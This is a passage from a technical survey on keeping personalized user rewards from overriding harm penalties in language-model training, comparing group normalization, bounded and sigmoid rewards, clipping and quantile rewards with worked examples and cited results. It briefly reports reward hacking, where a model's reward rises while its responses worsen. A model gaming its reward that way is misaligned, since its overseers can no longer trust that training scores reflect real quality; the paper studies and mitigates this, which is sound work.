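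The rewards for usefulness and security were each either 0 or 1 and had equal weights. A response that achieved only one goal couldn't outscore one that achieved both, so an unbounded preference like the one in the example never arose.

### GDPO: normalizing each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order of operations. Their method, which Nvidia released in January 2026, normalizes each reward within the group and adds the results afterwards. Applied to a personal reward and a harm score, it gives

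$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}-\lambda\,\frac{c_i-\operatorname{mean}(c)}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

The last step divides all the advantages in the training batch by their standard deviation, which scales them all by the same factor. Before that step, the four responses in the example score as follows.

| | Each safe response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 0 | 8 |
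| Harm score | 0 | 1 |
| Combined score, not normalized | 0 | 3 |
| Normalizing the sum (GRPO) | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Normalizing separately (GDPO) | +2.31 | −6.93 |

The harmful response is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean on both scores, so its advantage is 1.73 − 5 × 1.73 = 1.73 − 8.66 = −6.93. Replacing the personal reward of 8 with 8,000 would not change this advantage, because the standard deviation would grow proportionally.

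Liu and colleagues separated the rewards for a different reason. Adding them first discards information, because a response that satisfies two goals can get the same advantage as one that satisfies only one, depending on the other responses in the group. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for continuous rewards, the relevant case for learned personal rewards. If the other responses in the group stay the same, GRPO gives the same advantage to any two mixes of rewards with equal totals. At $\lambda=5$, a harmful response with a personal reward of 8 therefore gets the same advantage as a safe one with a personal reward of 3.

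Training with GDPO generally worked better than training with GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for the required format. With GDPO, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, another small model solved 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded a length limit less often with GDPO.

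The tool-calling model never produced the correct format when it was trained on the summed reward without dividing by its standard deviation. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. GRPO's division probably strengthens the effect of the smaller reward in groups where all responses are equally correct, because it scales up the difference in format. By the same logic, normalizing the sum could strengthen the harm signal on prompts where the user has no preference, but it doesn't help where the preference is strong.

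Girgis and colleagues use separate normalization in a training method with explicit limits on harm. Their method kept to those limits better than the summed version in a small grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without reducing performance. They acknowledge that it no longer optimizes exactly the original objective of reward minus weighted costs.

The closest test on helpfulness and safety found no benefit from GDPO. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with both methods and scored its harmlessness on three datasets. The scores were 3.49, 4.03 and 6.34 with GRPO on the summed rewards, and 3.44, 4.02 and 6.33 with GDPO. This may be because the two rewards already had similar spreads, in which case dividing each by its own standard deviation barely changes the balance. The experiment used the same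 rewards for everyone, so it didn't test what happens when one user's rewards are several times as large as another's.

### How large the weight must be

None of these papers calculates how heavily harm must be weighted to keep every safe response in a group above every harmful one, but the calculation is short. After normalization, the personal rewards of $G$ responses have a mean of 0 and squares that add up to $G$. The gap between two personal rewards is largest when one is $+\sqrt{G/2}$, the other is $-\sqrt{G/2}$, and the rest are 0, so it can't exceed $\sqrt{2G}$.

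For a harm score that is either 0 or 1, the normalized gap is 1 divided by the standard deviation. If a share $q$ of the group is harmful, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is at most 0.5. The gap is thus at least 2, and it is smallest when half the responses are harmful. Safe responses always come first if $2\lambda>\sqrt{2G}$, or

$$\lambda>\sqrt{G/2}$$

This requires a weight above 2 for groups of 8 and above about 5.7 for groups of 64. Larger groups need more because one response can stand out further from the rest. A designer who only wants the best safe response to beat every harmful one needs a weight of about 1.6 for groups of 8 and about 4.1 for groups of 64.

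The guarantee holds even for an unbounded reward, but it covers only the ranking of responses within a group. If every response in a group is equally harmful, the harm scores cancel out, and the personal reward alone determines which one training reinforces.

A correct ranking also doesn't ensure that training will achieve the goal with the larger weight. In one of Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, keeping answers short was much easier to learn than solving the problems. With both GRPO and GDPO, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to the AIME problems were too long. Only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

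The calculation also assumes that harm is all or nothing. Suppose the harm scores are 0, 0, 1 and 10, and the user gives the third response a personal reward of 8 and the others 0. The fourth response's extreme score raises the standard deviation of the harm scores to 4.2. With $\lambda=5$, the harm penalty then puts the third response only 1.2 points behind the safe ones, while the user's preference puts it 2.3 points ahead. The third response ranks first even though $\lambda$ is well above the limit of 1.4 for a group of four, and it would have ranked below the safe responses if the fourth had not been in the group.

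### Weak preferences at full strength

Separate normalization removes the size of a user's preference. If the personal rewards in the example were 0, 0, 0 and 0.08, the normalized reward of the harmful response would still be 1.73. Both users in the wedding example would have the same normalized gap in a given group, even though one only leans towards drastic advice and the other almost always picks it.

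Separate normalization can let a preference override the harmlessness penalty where it did not before. At $\lambda=0.5$, a preference worth 0.08 points is far too small to outweigh the raw penalty of 0.5. After separate normalization, the harmful response has an advantage of 1.73 − 0.87 = +0.87 and ranks first. A penalty weight that was ample for mild preferences can therefore become too small, so a designer who normalizes needs to choose the weight again.

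The preference may not be real. Some of Zhang and He's personal reward models gave nearly constant scores, and dividing those scores by their tiny standard deviation would make random variation look like a strong preference. With a large enough weight on harm, harmful responses still wouldn't score highest, but the choice among safe responses would be personalized based on noise.

### A harm score that barely varies

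The same thing can happen to the harm score, and the penalty weight then multiplies the error. In the earlier question about how to kill a frozen process, suppose all four answers are harmless and the harm model scores them 0.010, 0.012, 0.009 and 0.011. The user gives the second answer a personal reward of 8 and the others 0. At $\lambda=5$, the raw penalties differ by at most 0.015 points, so the user's favourite wins easily. After separate normalization, its advantage is 1.73 − 6.71 = −4.98, the lowest of the four. The third answer comes first with +6.13 because its harm score happens to be the lowest.

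*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives how quickly this problem grows. When training divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so harm scores in a personalized system would usually be nearly constant.

A designer can limit the damage by setting a minimum value for the denominator. With a minimum of 0.1, the four harm scores would contribute at most 0.075 points each, and the user's favourite would win again. The $\epsilon$ in the standard formulas is too small to do this. But the designer then has to choose a scale again, because the minimum determines how large a difference in harm scores must be to count fully.

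The designer can also normalize only the personal reward and leave the harm score in its original units. The personal gap still can't exceed $\sqrt{2G}$, so a harm difference of 1 is decisive if $\lambda$ is above 4 for groups of 8 or 11.3 for groups of 64. In the example about the frozen process, the harm scores would have almost no influence. Leaving the harm score unnormalized works because the harm model is the same for everyone, so the designer can calibrate its scale once.

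### P-GRPO: scaling by past rewards

Using past rewards instead of the current group preserves some information about how strong a preference is. In March 2026, researchers at Apple proposed personalized GRPO, or P-GRPO, which sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ for each cluster $p$. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare its advantage with GRPO's, $A_i$, as follows:

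$$\tilde A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,A_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current group. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their order. The factor $\sigma_G/\sigma_p$ makes the advantages larger when the user's preferences on this prompt are stronger than usual for the cluster, and smaller when they are weaker.

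Wang and colleagues tested the method on predicting which film a user would watch next. P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GRPO. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, was nearly as accurate at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points. P-GRPO's advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random. None of these tests included a harm penalty.

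Suppose a designer scales the personal reward by the cluster's past standard deviation, $\sigma_p$, and normalizes the harm score within the group. In the four-response example, the harmful response then wins when $\sigma_G/\sigma_p$ exceeds $\lambda$, where $\sigma_G$ is the current standard deviation, 3.46. With $\lambda=5$, the safe responses win if $\sigma_p$ is 2, because the ratio is 1.7. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, the ratio is 6.9 and the harmful response wins.

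A past value of 0.5 is plausible for users who have mostly asked about topics they don't feel strongly about. When they first ask about extreme dieting, their preference may be many times stronger than any in the cluster's history. The same scaling does prevent weak preferences from reaching full strength. For example, a reward of 0.08 in a cluster with a standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.04.

Sharing statistics within a cluster also brings back differences in scale among its members. If one user's reward model produces scores ten times as large as the others in the cluster, that user's preferences remain ten times as large after scaling. Separate statistics for each user would remove this difference, but a new user's few choices provide little data for estimating them.

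## Bounding the personal reward

Group normalization limits a preference only relative to the other responses in the group, and it can inflate a mild preference to full strength. A designer can instead limit the personal reward itself. Suppose $r_u(x,y)$ always lies between $-B$ and $B$, so that no user's reward gap can exceed $2B$. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference in harm cost that the designer considers important. If

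$$\lambda>\frac{2B}{\delta}$$

then no user's preference can lift a response above a safe alternative whose harm cost is lower by $\delta$ or more. Lin and Brown's theorem takes the same form when an agent acts only once, but it assumes that users' rewards have a limit. Here the designer imposes the limit, so it also covers future users and responses that nobody has judged.

With $B=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, any $\lambda$ above 4 is enough. At $\lambda=4.5$, an error of 0.01 in the harm score offsets 0.045 points of personal reward, about 2% of the reward's full range. In the earlier example with an unbounded reward and a $\lambda$ of 1,000, the same error offset 10 points. But a bound doesn't correct large errors. If the harm model assigns a harm score of 0.5 to the correct answer about the frozen process, the penalty is 2.25 points, and every user gets a refusal however much they want the answer.

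The rule guarantees a ranking, which settles best-of-N selection whenever a safe response is among the N. In KL-regularized training, it guarantees only that training lowers the odds of the harmful response relative to the safe one. To lower them at least $F$-fold for every user, the designer needs

$$\lambda\delta\;\ge\;2B+\beta\log F$$

At $\beta=1$, the penalty of 2.25 points lowers the odds by only 22% for the most extreme user. Lowering them a hundredfold takes a penalty of 6.6 points at $\beta=1$, but less than 2.5 points at $\beta=0.1$.

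The bound also restricts harmless personalization. Training can change the odds between two equally safe responses by a factor of at most $e^{2B/\beta}$. With $B=1$, this maximum is about 7.4 at $\beta=1$ and 485 million at $\beta=0.1$. A designer who sets a tight bound therefore also needs a small $\beta$, or users will hardly notice the personalization.

### Clipping

The simplest bound replaces every reward above $B$ with $B$ and every reward below $-B$ with $-B$. Before applying this bound, the designer has to subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, because the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores could otherwise push every response's reward to the limit.

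Clipping erases differences in preference only beyond the limits. The user who loves blunt orders gave 0 points to the gentle moderate plan, 8 to the blunt plan and 9 to the blunt near-starvation diet. With the gentle plan as the reference and $B=3$, the 8 and the 9 both become 3, so any harm penalty puts the diet below the blunt plan. But a blunt plan with recipes the user adores, worth 12 points, also becomes 3. It then has no advantage in personal reward over the ordinary blunt plan, and noise in the harm score may determine which one the user gets.

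How much this matters depends on whether large differences in reward reflect differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) reports reward scores for several answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Clipping away that 18-point difference would lose no useful information, because both answers are correct.

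Experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the limits have to stay fixed. The researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Training on the raw reward led to reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Fixed ceilings, such as 5 points, reduced the problem. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of a running mean did not reduce it, and the resulting model lost every comparison with the model it started from. A likely reason is that the running limits rise along with the rewards. With running limits, a designer also has no fixed $B$ from which to calculate $\lambda$.

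### The sigmoid of a centred reward

A smooth bound keeps some difference between any two rewards. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward. It subtracts the reward of each of $M$ reference responses, applies the logistic function and averages the results:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability of preferring the response to that reference, so the average lies between 0 and 1. With many references, it approaches a win rate over a population of responses. The largest possible gap is therefore 1, and the rule for $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda>1/\delta$.

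If the moderate plan is the only reference in the wedding example, it scores 0.5 for both users. The diet scores 0.73 for the user who leans towards drastic advice and 0.99 for the one who almost always picks it. The diet's harm cost is 2, so a $\lambda$ of 0.6 subtracts 1.2 points, which lowers those scores to −0.47 and −0.21, and both users get the plan. A user who exaggerates by always picking the diet can raise its score to at most 1 before the penalty, which is still too low to beat the plan.

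Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it rises fastest near the reference reward, where training begins, and flattens where reward hacking is more likely. By default, they sampled ten reference responses per prompt from the starting model, but one worked about as well. Applying the sigmoid without subtracting a reference reward worked much worse.

They compared several transformations after one pass through the training data. The table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts, as judged by another language model and adjusted for length. It also gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The starting model scored 4.6 on MT-Bench.

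| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Normalized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped at running limits | 0% | 1.3 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred reward | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Sigmoid of the centred reward | 70.8% | 5.1 |

When training continued for a second pass, the win rate fell for the model trained on rescaled rewards but stayed high for the one trained with the sigmoid. Two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of responses themselves. They preferred the response from a model trained with the sigmoid on another dataset about 70% of the time.

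The reward model's preference probabilities matched judged quality only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference. A lead of 5 or 10 points may therefore indicate little more about quality than a lead of 2. If personal rewards behave similarly, a bound would discard mostly unreliable differences. But Fu and colleagues used a single reward for everyone and no harm penalty. Their results support bounding rewards to stabilize training, but the claim that a bound keeps personal preferences from overriding the harm penalty is supported only by the arithmetic.

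### The log-sigmoid and the logical AND

Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid gives a transformation with a different justification. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues start from what training should achieve. Let $G$ be the event that a response is good. They want the trained model to produce what the starting model would produce if one kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, that means multiplying the starting probability of each response by $P(G\mid x,y)$. With an exponent that controls the strength of the effect, the target is

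$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(G\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal KL-regularized policy multiplies the starting probability by $\exp(u/\beta)$, where $u$ is the training reward. The two expressions match if $u=\log P(G\mid x,y)$. Wang and colleagues then count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that, so

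$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The transformed reward never exceeds 0. Suppose people prefer response A to the reference 99% of the time and response B to the reference 99.9% of the time. At $\beta=1$, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of B relative to A by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

The same reasoning applies to combining several properties. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and response, the probability that a response is both helpful and harmless is the product of the two probabilities. The transformed rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, so adding them gives the logarithm of that product.

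This breaks the earlier tie between the balanced response (90% on both properties) and the lopsided one (99% on helpfulness, 45% on harmlessness). The products are 0.81 and 0.446. At $\beta=1$, training now favours the balanced response by 1.8 to 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ by about 395 to 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the transformed sum on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median response on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. It also did better in best-of-N selection with up to 191 responses. They credit that gain mainly to the logical AND, because best-of-N selection doesn't change the model and leaves little room for reward hacking.

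Models trained on the transformed rewards also relied less on shortcuts, such as turning every answer into a list or telling people to consult a professional. Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference reward alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse than no transformation.

Fu and colleagues had less success with the log-sigmoid, as the table shows. They used a different language model and dataset, and a single general preference reward instead of two separate rewards, so the results don't directly conflict.

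### Capped gains and unlimited losses

The log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. Well below the reference it is nearly linear, so each point of raw reward that a response loses lowers its transformed reward by almost a full point. Using the log-sigmoid for the personal reward therefore limits how much a user's preference for the harmful response can raise its score, but not how much their dislike of the safe response can lower that one's.

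Suppose the model can only refuse or give harmful instructions. The user would prefer the refusal to the reference answer with probability 0.001 and the harmful instructions with probability 0.99. On safety, the probabilities are 0.5 for the refusal and 0.02 for the instructions. With $\beta=1$ and equal starting odds, three ways of combining the scores give the following results.

| Personal term | Safety term | Odds after training |
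|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | Raw reward | about 2,000 to 1 for the harmful response |
| Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | about 40 to 1 for the harmful response |
| Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | about 9 to 1 for the refusal |

In the middle row, the products are 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. Both responses are very unlikely to be good on both counts, but the refusal is even less likely to be. This follows from the stated goal, which treats an unwelcome answer and a dangerous one as the same kind of failure.

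In the bottom row, the personal term can contribute at most 1 point. The refusal totals 0.001 + log 0.5 = −0.69 and the harmful response 0.99 + log 0.02 = −2.92. Whatever the user prefers, the safe response wins whenever its safety probability is more than $e$ (about 2.7) times that of the harmful one. The safety term's lack of a lower bound is useful because the penalty keeps growing as responses get more dangerous. Its upper bound also helps, because responses that are all clearly safer than the reference get nearly equal safety scores, which leaves the choice among them to the user's taste.

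A user needn't be unusual to dislike refusals this much when the reference is a good, helpful answer. The log-sigmoid works better when the model has something safe to offer that the user likes. If $a$ is the personal reward of the safe response minus that of the reference, the harmful response can lead on the personal term by no more than

$$\log\left(1+e^{-a}\right)$$

The limit is 0.69 when the user likes the safe response as much as the reference ($a = 0$), and 6.9 for the refusal above. Suppose a safe alternative has the same safety probability as the refusal, and the user would prefer it to the reference 20% of the time. Training favours this alternative over the harmful response by 5 to 1, even with log-sigmoids on both terms.

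Another fix is to add a floor to the log-sigmoid. A floor of −1 on the personal term would also favour the refusal by about 9 to 1, but all responses that the user prefers to the reference less than 37% of the time would get the same personal reward. *LongR* (2026), which trains models to reason about long documents, used a reward with a ceiling of 1 and no floor. Adding a floor of −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.2% to 37.0%. The benchmark did not measure safety, but the result suggests that a floor needn't reduce performance.

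One-sided bounds remain in use. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, apply one to image and video models:

$$\eta\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-T}{\eta}\right)$$

The target $T$ is the 75th percentile of the rewards of real examples with the desired style, and $\eta$ is half their interquartile range, a measure of spread. In a video model trained towards a Japanese anime style, the bound lowered the style score slightly, from 69.5 with the raw reward to 68.7 (the untrained model scored 59.3). It also raised an automatic rating of video quality from 3.91 to 4.00.

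If this formula were adapted to personal rewards, the factor $\eta$ in front would make the bound depend on the scale of each user's rewards. Multiplying a user's rewards by ten also multiplies $T$ and $\eta$ by ten, so the most a response can gain above the target, $0.69\eta$, grows tenfold. Dropping the factor would remove this dependence.

### The reference response

The reference determines which of a user's preferences the bound compresses. Suppose that for the user who almost always picks the diet, a refusal scores −2.5, the moderate plan 0.5 and the diet 5.5. The sigmoid of the centred reward depends on the reference as follows.

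| Reference | Refusal | Moderate plan | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Moderate plan | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Diet | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

With a refusal as the reference, the diet scores only 0.05 higher than the plan, so a tiny penalty makes the plan win. But the same compression shrinks the gap between every pair of decent answers, so little personalization remains. With the diet as the reference, the user's preference for the plan over a refusal almost disappears, so the model gains little by offering the plan when it can't offer the diet.

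A good, safe answer is a better choice of reference. It keeps ordinary preferences on the steep part of the curve, and the harmful response can't score more than 0.5 above it. If the model can always give a safe answer that the user likes at least as much as the reference, half the usual penalty is enough.

Wang and colleagues use different references for harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that", because a refusal is safe enough. For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses per prompt and train two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They use these predictions to estimate a high percentile as the reference, the 85th when training for helpfulness alone and the 75th when combining it with harmlessness. They don't weight the two terms, because the references already have a similar effect. Lowering the helpfulness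 reference makes the helpfulness reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

In a personalized system, the same percentile would correspond to a different reward for each user. Predicting that reward would require a model that accounts for the user, or many samples per prompt. It would take less work to write or generate one safe reference answer per prompt and score it with each user's reward model. Fu and colleagues' result with a single reference is encouraging, although their reward wasn't personal.

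### Bounding before or after other steps

The designer has to bound the personal reward before subtracting the harm penalty. Bounding the total instead doesn't change the ranking. In the original wedding example, the totals for the user who almost always picks the diet were 0.5 for the plan and 2.5 for the diet. A sigmoid turns them into 0.62 and 0.92, so best-of-N still returns the diet. In KL-regularized training at $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid weakens the push towards the diet from a factor of 485 million to about 20. The starting model's caution then has more influence, but training still pushes towards the diet.

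Clipping the total reward can even remove a safe response's lead. Suppose the plan has a personal reward of 4, and the diet has 6.5 minus a penalty of 3. The plan leads 4 to 3.5, but clipping both totals at 3 makes them equal. Similarly, clipping at −3 gives a catastrophic response a total no lower than a mildly harmful one's.

An experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues illustrates the risk of limiting a reward that already mixes two goals. They trained reward models on pairs of responses, most of which favoured following instructions correctly, while the rest favoured hedging words such as "possibly". They then trained a language model on each reward after clipping the most extreme 20% of scores. Clipping worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging, but they called the result "disastrous" when 20% did. They suspect that clipping reduced the reward for following instructions instead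 of limiting the hedging. Neither goal concerned safety, but a clipped sum of personal reward and harm penalty could fail in the same way.

Normalization after bounding can undo the bound. Suppose four responses have bounded personal rewards of 0.990, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.999. Normalizing these rewards separately within the group puts the last one 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for raw rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8. The largest possible gap is again $\sqrt{2G}$, or 4 for a group of eight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) analyses this effect in training with several rewards. When designers normalize each reward separately and add the results with fixed weights, a reward already near its upper limit can keep substantial influence. The paper's remedy is to reduce the weight of rewards as they approach their limits.

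Under GRPO, a large enough $\lambda$ still ranks the safe responses first. But as Weng and colleagues point out, dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the information a bound adds about how close the rewards are to the target. They instead divide by a number they estimate at the start of each training stage and then hold fixed. With this and several other changes, a smaller video model's style score reached 71.7, compared with 67.2 under ordinary GRPO.

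The same division may help explain why Fu and colleagues' sigmoid had less effect under GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, but with Qwen3-4B it was 81% with it and 84% without it. Fu and colleagues favour another explanation, that the sigmoid works largely by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

Normalizing before bounding avoids these problems. Dividing each user's centred rewards by that user's typical spread and then applying the sigmoid would put most users on the same part of the curve, and the largest gap would still be 1. An unreliable estimate of the spread would affect how strongly the model is personalized, but it couldn't break the guarantee.

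### Shrinkage toward a prior

A designer can also try to keep the reward model from becoming too confident. Hong and colleagues' steerable reward model, which takes a user's example choices as input, does this with a prior, which is an assumption about preferences made before seeing any evidence. For each pair of responses, the model estimates the probability that the user prefers one to the other, along with its confidence in that estimate. Training rewards accurate predictions but adds a penalty for moving away from the prior. The weight of this penalty is $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $k$ is a constant, so the prior matters less as the number of examples grows.

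Their Theorem 3.2 gives the best prediction for a pair in which the user picked the first response. With a uniform prior, which treats all preference probabilities as equally likely, the optimum is

$$\mu^{*}=\frac{1+N/k}{2+N/k},\qquad \log\frac{\mu^{*}}{1-\mu^{*}}=\log\left(1+\frac{N}{k}\right)$$

At $k=1$, this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$ for another success after $N$ successes in a row. The reward gap is the log-odds of this probability.

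| Examples | Reward gap at k = 1 | Reward gap at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

The gap grows slowly but without limit. A 5-point penalty would outweigh it for the first 147 examples at $k=1$, but only for the first 14 at $k=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues chose for their main model. They trained that model with at most 16 examples at a time, so the larger figures are inferred from the loss and were not observed.

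Holding the weight of the prior constant, instead of dividing it by $N$, puts a ceiling on the optimal gap. At a constant weight of 0.1, the optimal gap is $\log 11$, or 2.4, for any number of examples. Hong and colleagues also tested this version with mixtures of ordinary and reversed safety examples. With 32 examples, the model's choices differed from the proportions in the mixture by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 10 when the weight fell with $N$. With 4 examples, the constant weight did better, with an average difference of 20 points compared with 24. The ceiling therefore makes the model somewhat less accurate for users with long histories.

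Even this ceiling applies only to the optimum on training pairs. The network can still produce a larger gap for an unfamiliar response, such as the 600-calorie meal plan. The same is true with the regularization terms that Cai and colleagues suggest for keeping personal rewards within acceptable limits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) also uses a prior, but its rewards, which can't fall below zero, have no upper limit.

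The score that Hong and colleagues use to train language models would undo much of the shrinkage. It multiplies each response's reward by the model's confidence, which grows with the number of examples. At the optimum for 16 examples and $k=1$, if both responses have the same confidence score, the multiplier is 8.5 and the gap rises from 2.8 to 24. They call the score a heuristic. It worked well in their tests on mathematics, but those tests had no harm penalty.

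The probability $\mu^{*}$ would be a safer choice because it can't exceed 1, however many examples the user adds. If the second response in each pair is a fixed reference, $\mu^{*}$ is the sigmoid of the centred reward, with the shrinkage already included. At $k=1$, it is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after 16.

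## Replacing reward size with rank

The sigmoid limits large reward gaps, but below the limit it still depends on how large the raw scores are. A rank-based reward discards the size of the scores and keeps only their order. One version is the quantile reward, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that a response beats:

$$q_u(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y')<r_u(x,y)\big]$$

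A share lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible reward gap is 1 for every user.

Suppose a model writes five responses and a user's reward model scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40. The first four are safe, and the last has a harm cost of 1. If the references for each response are the other four, the scores are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
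| Raw reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 |
| Quantile reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Raw reward minus penalty, λ = 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| Quantile minus penalty, λ = 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −4 |
| Quantile minus penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

At $\lambda=5$, the harmful response wins on raw rewards and comes last on quantiles. Replacing the 40 with 4 or 4 million would leave the quantiles unchanged. At $\lambda=0.2$, however, the harmful response still wins, by 0.8 to 0.75. (Some definitions let a response count itself among the references. The steps are then 0.2, and the top two responses tie.)

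The designer must therefore still choose a weight, but that weight now means the same thing for every user. At $\lambda=0.2$, one unit of harm cancels the advantage of outranking 20% more of the reference responses. When $\lambda>1$, one unit of harm outweighs even the strongest possible preference. If harm is graded, $\lambda$ must exceed $1/\delta$, as with the sigmoid, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in harm that matters.

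Ranking also removes the effect of many accidental increases in the size of personal rewards. A user who repeats the same choice a thousand times, or calls every preference "much better", can widen the raw gaps between rewards, but the quantiles change only if the order does. Ranking doesn't correct errors in the order, such as those Zhang and He found in personal reward models that scored worse candidates higher.

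### Training on quantiles

Matrenok and two colleagues developed a training method based on quantile rewards for a reason unrelated to safety. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the formula for the best KL-regularized policy and rearrange it:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

If $Z(x)$ were known, a designer could train on one response at a time, adjusting the model until the left side matched the right. But $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over everything the starting model might write, and it depends mostly on a few rare, high-scoring responses. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. DPO avoids having to estimate $Z(x)$ by training on pairs of responses, in which it cancels.

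Quantiles make $Z(x)$ easy to calculate. A response drawn from the starting model is equally likely to land anywhere in that model's own ranking, so its quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. (This assumes that ties are rare.) The average is then

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right)$$

The method, QRPO, first samples between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt from the starting model and scores them. For each training response, it then computes the share of references that score no higher. Finally, it adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to minimize

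$$\left(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2$$

At the start of training, this raises the probability of a response only if its quantile exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.77 at $\beta=0.1$.

The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{q/\beta}/Z$. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the multiplier is at most roughly $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, a harmful response that the starting model gives 0.1% of the time rises to at most about 1%, even without a harm penalty. With raw rewards at the same $\beta$, the user with a gap of 6.9 received the harmful response almost every time despite a 5-point penalty.

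This limit resembles the one in best-of-N selection, which also depends only on the order of responses. Matrenok and colleagues draw on earlier results showing that training on the logarithm of the quantile produces the best-of-N distribution with $N=1/\beta+1$. For small $\beta$, training on the plain quantile produces nearly the same policy. At $\beta=0.1$, N is 11. If the top-ranked response has a starting probability of 0.1%, best-of-11 returns it about 1.1% of the time.

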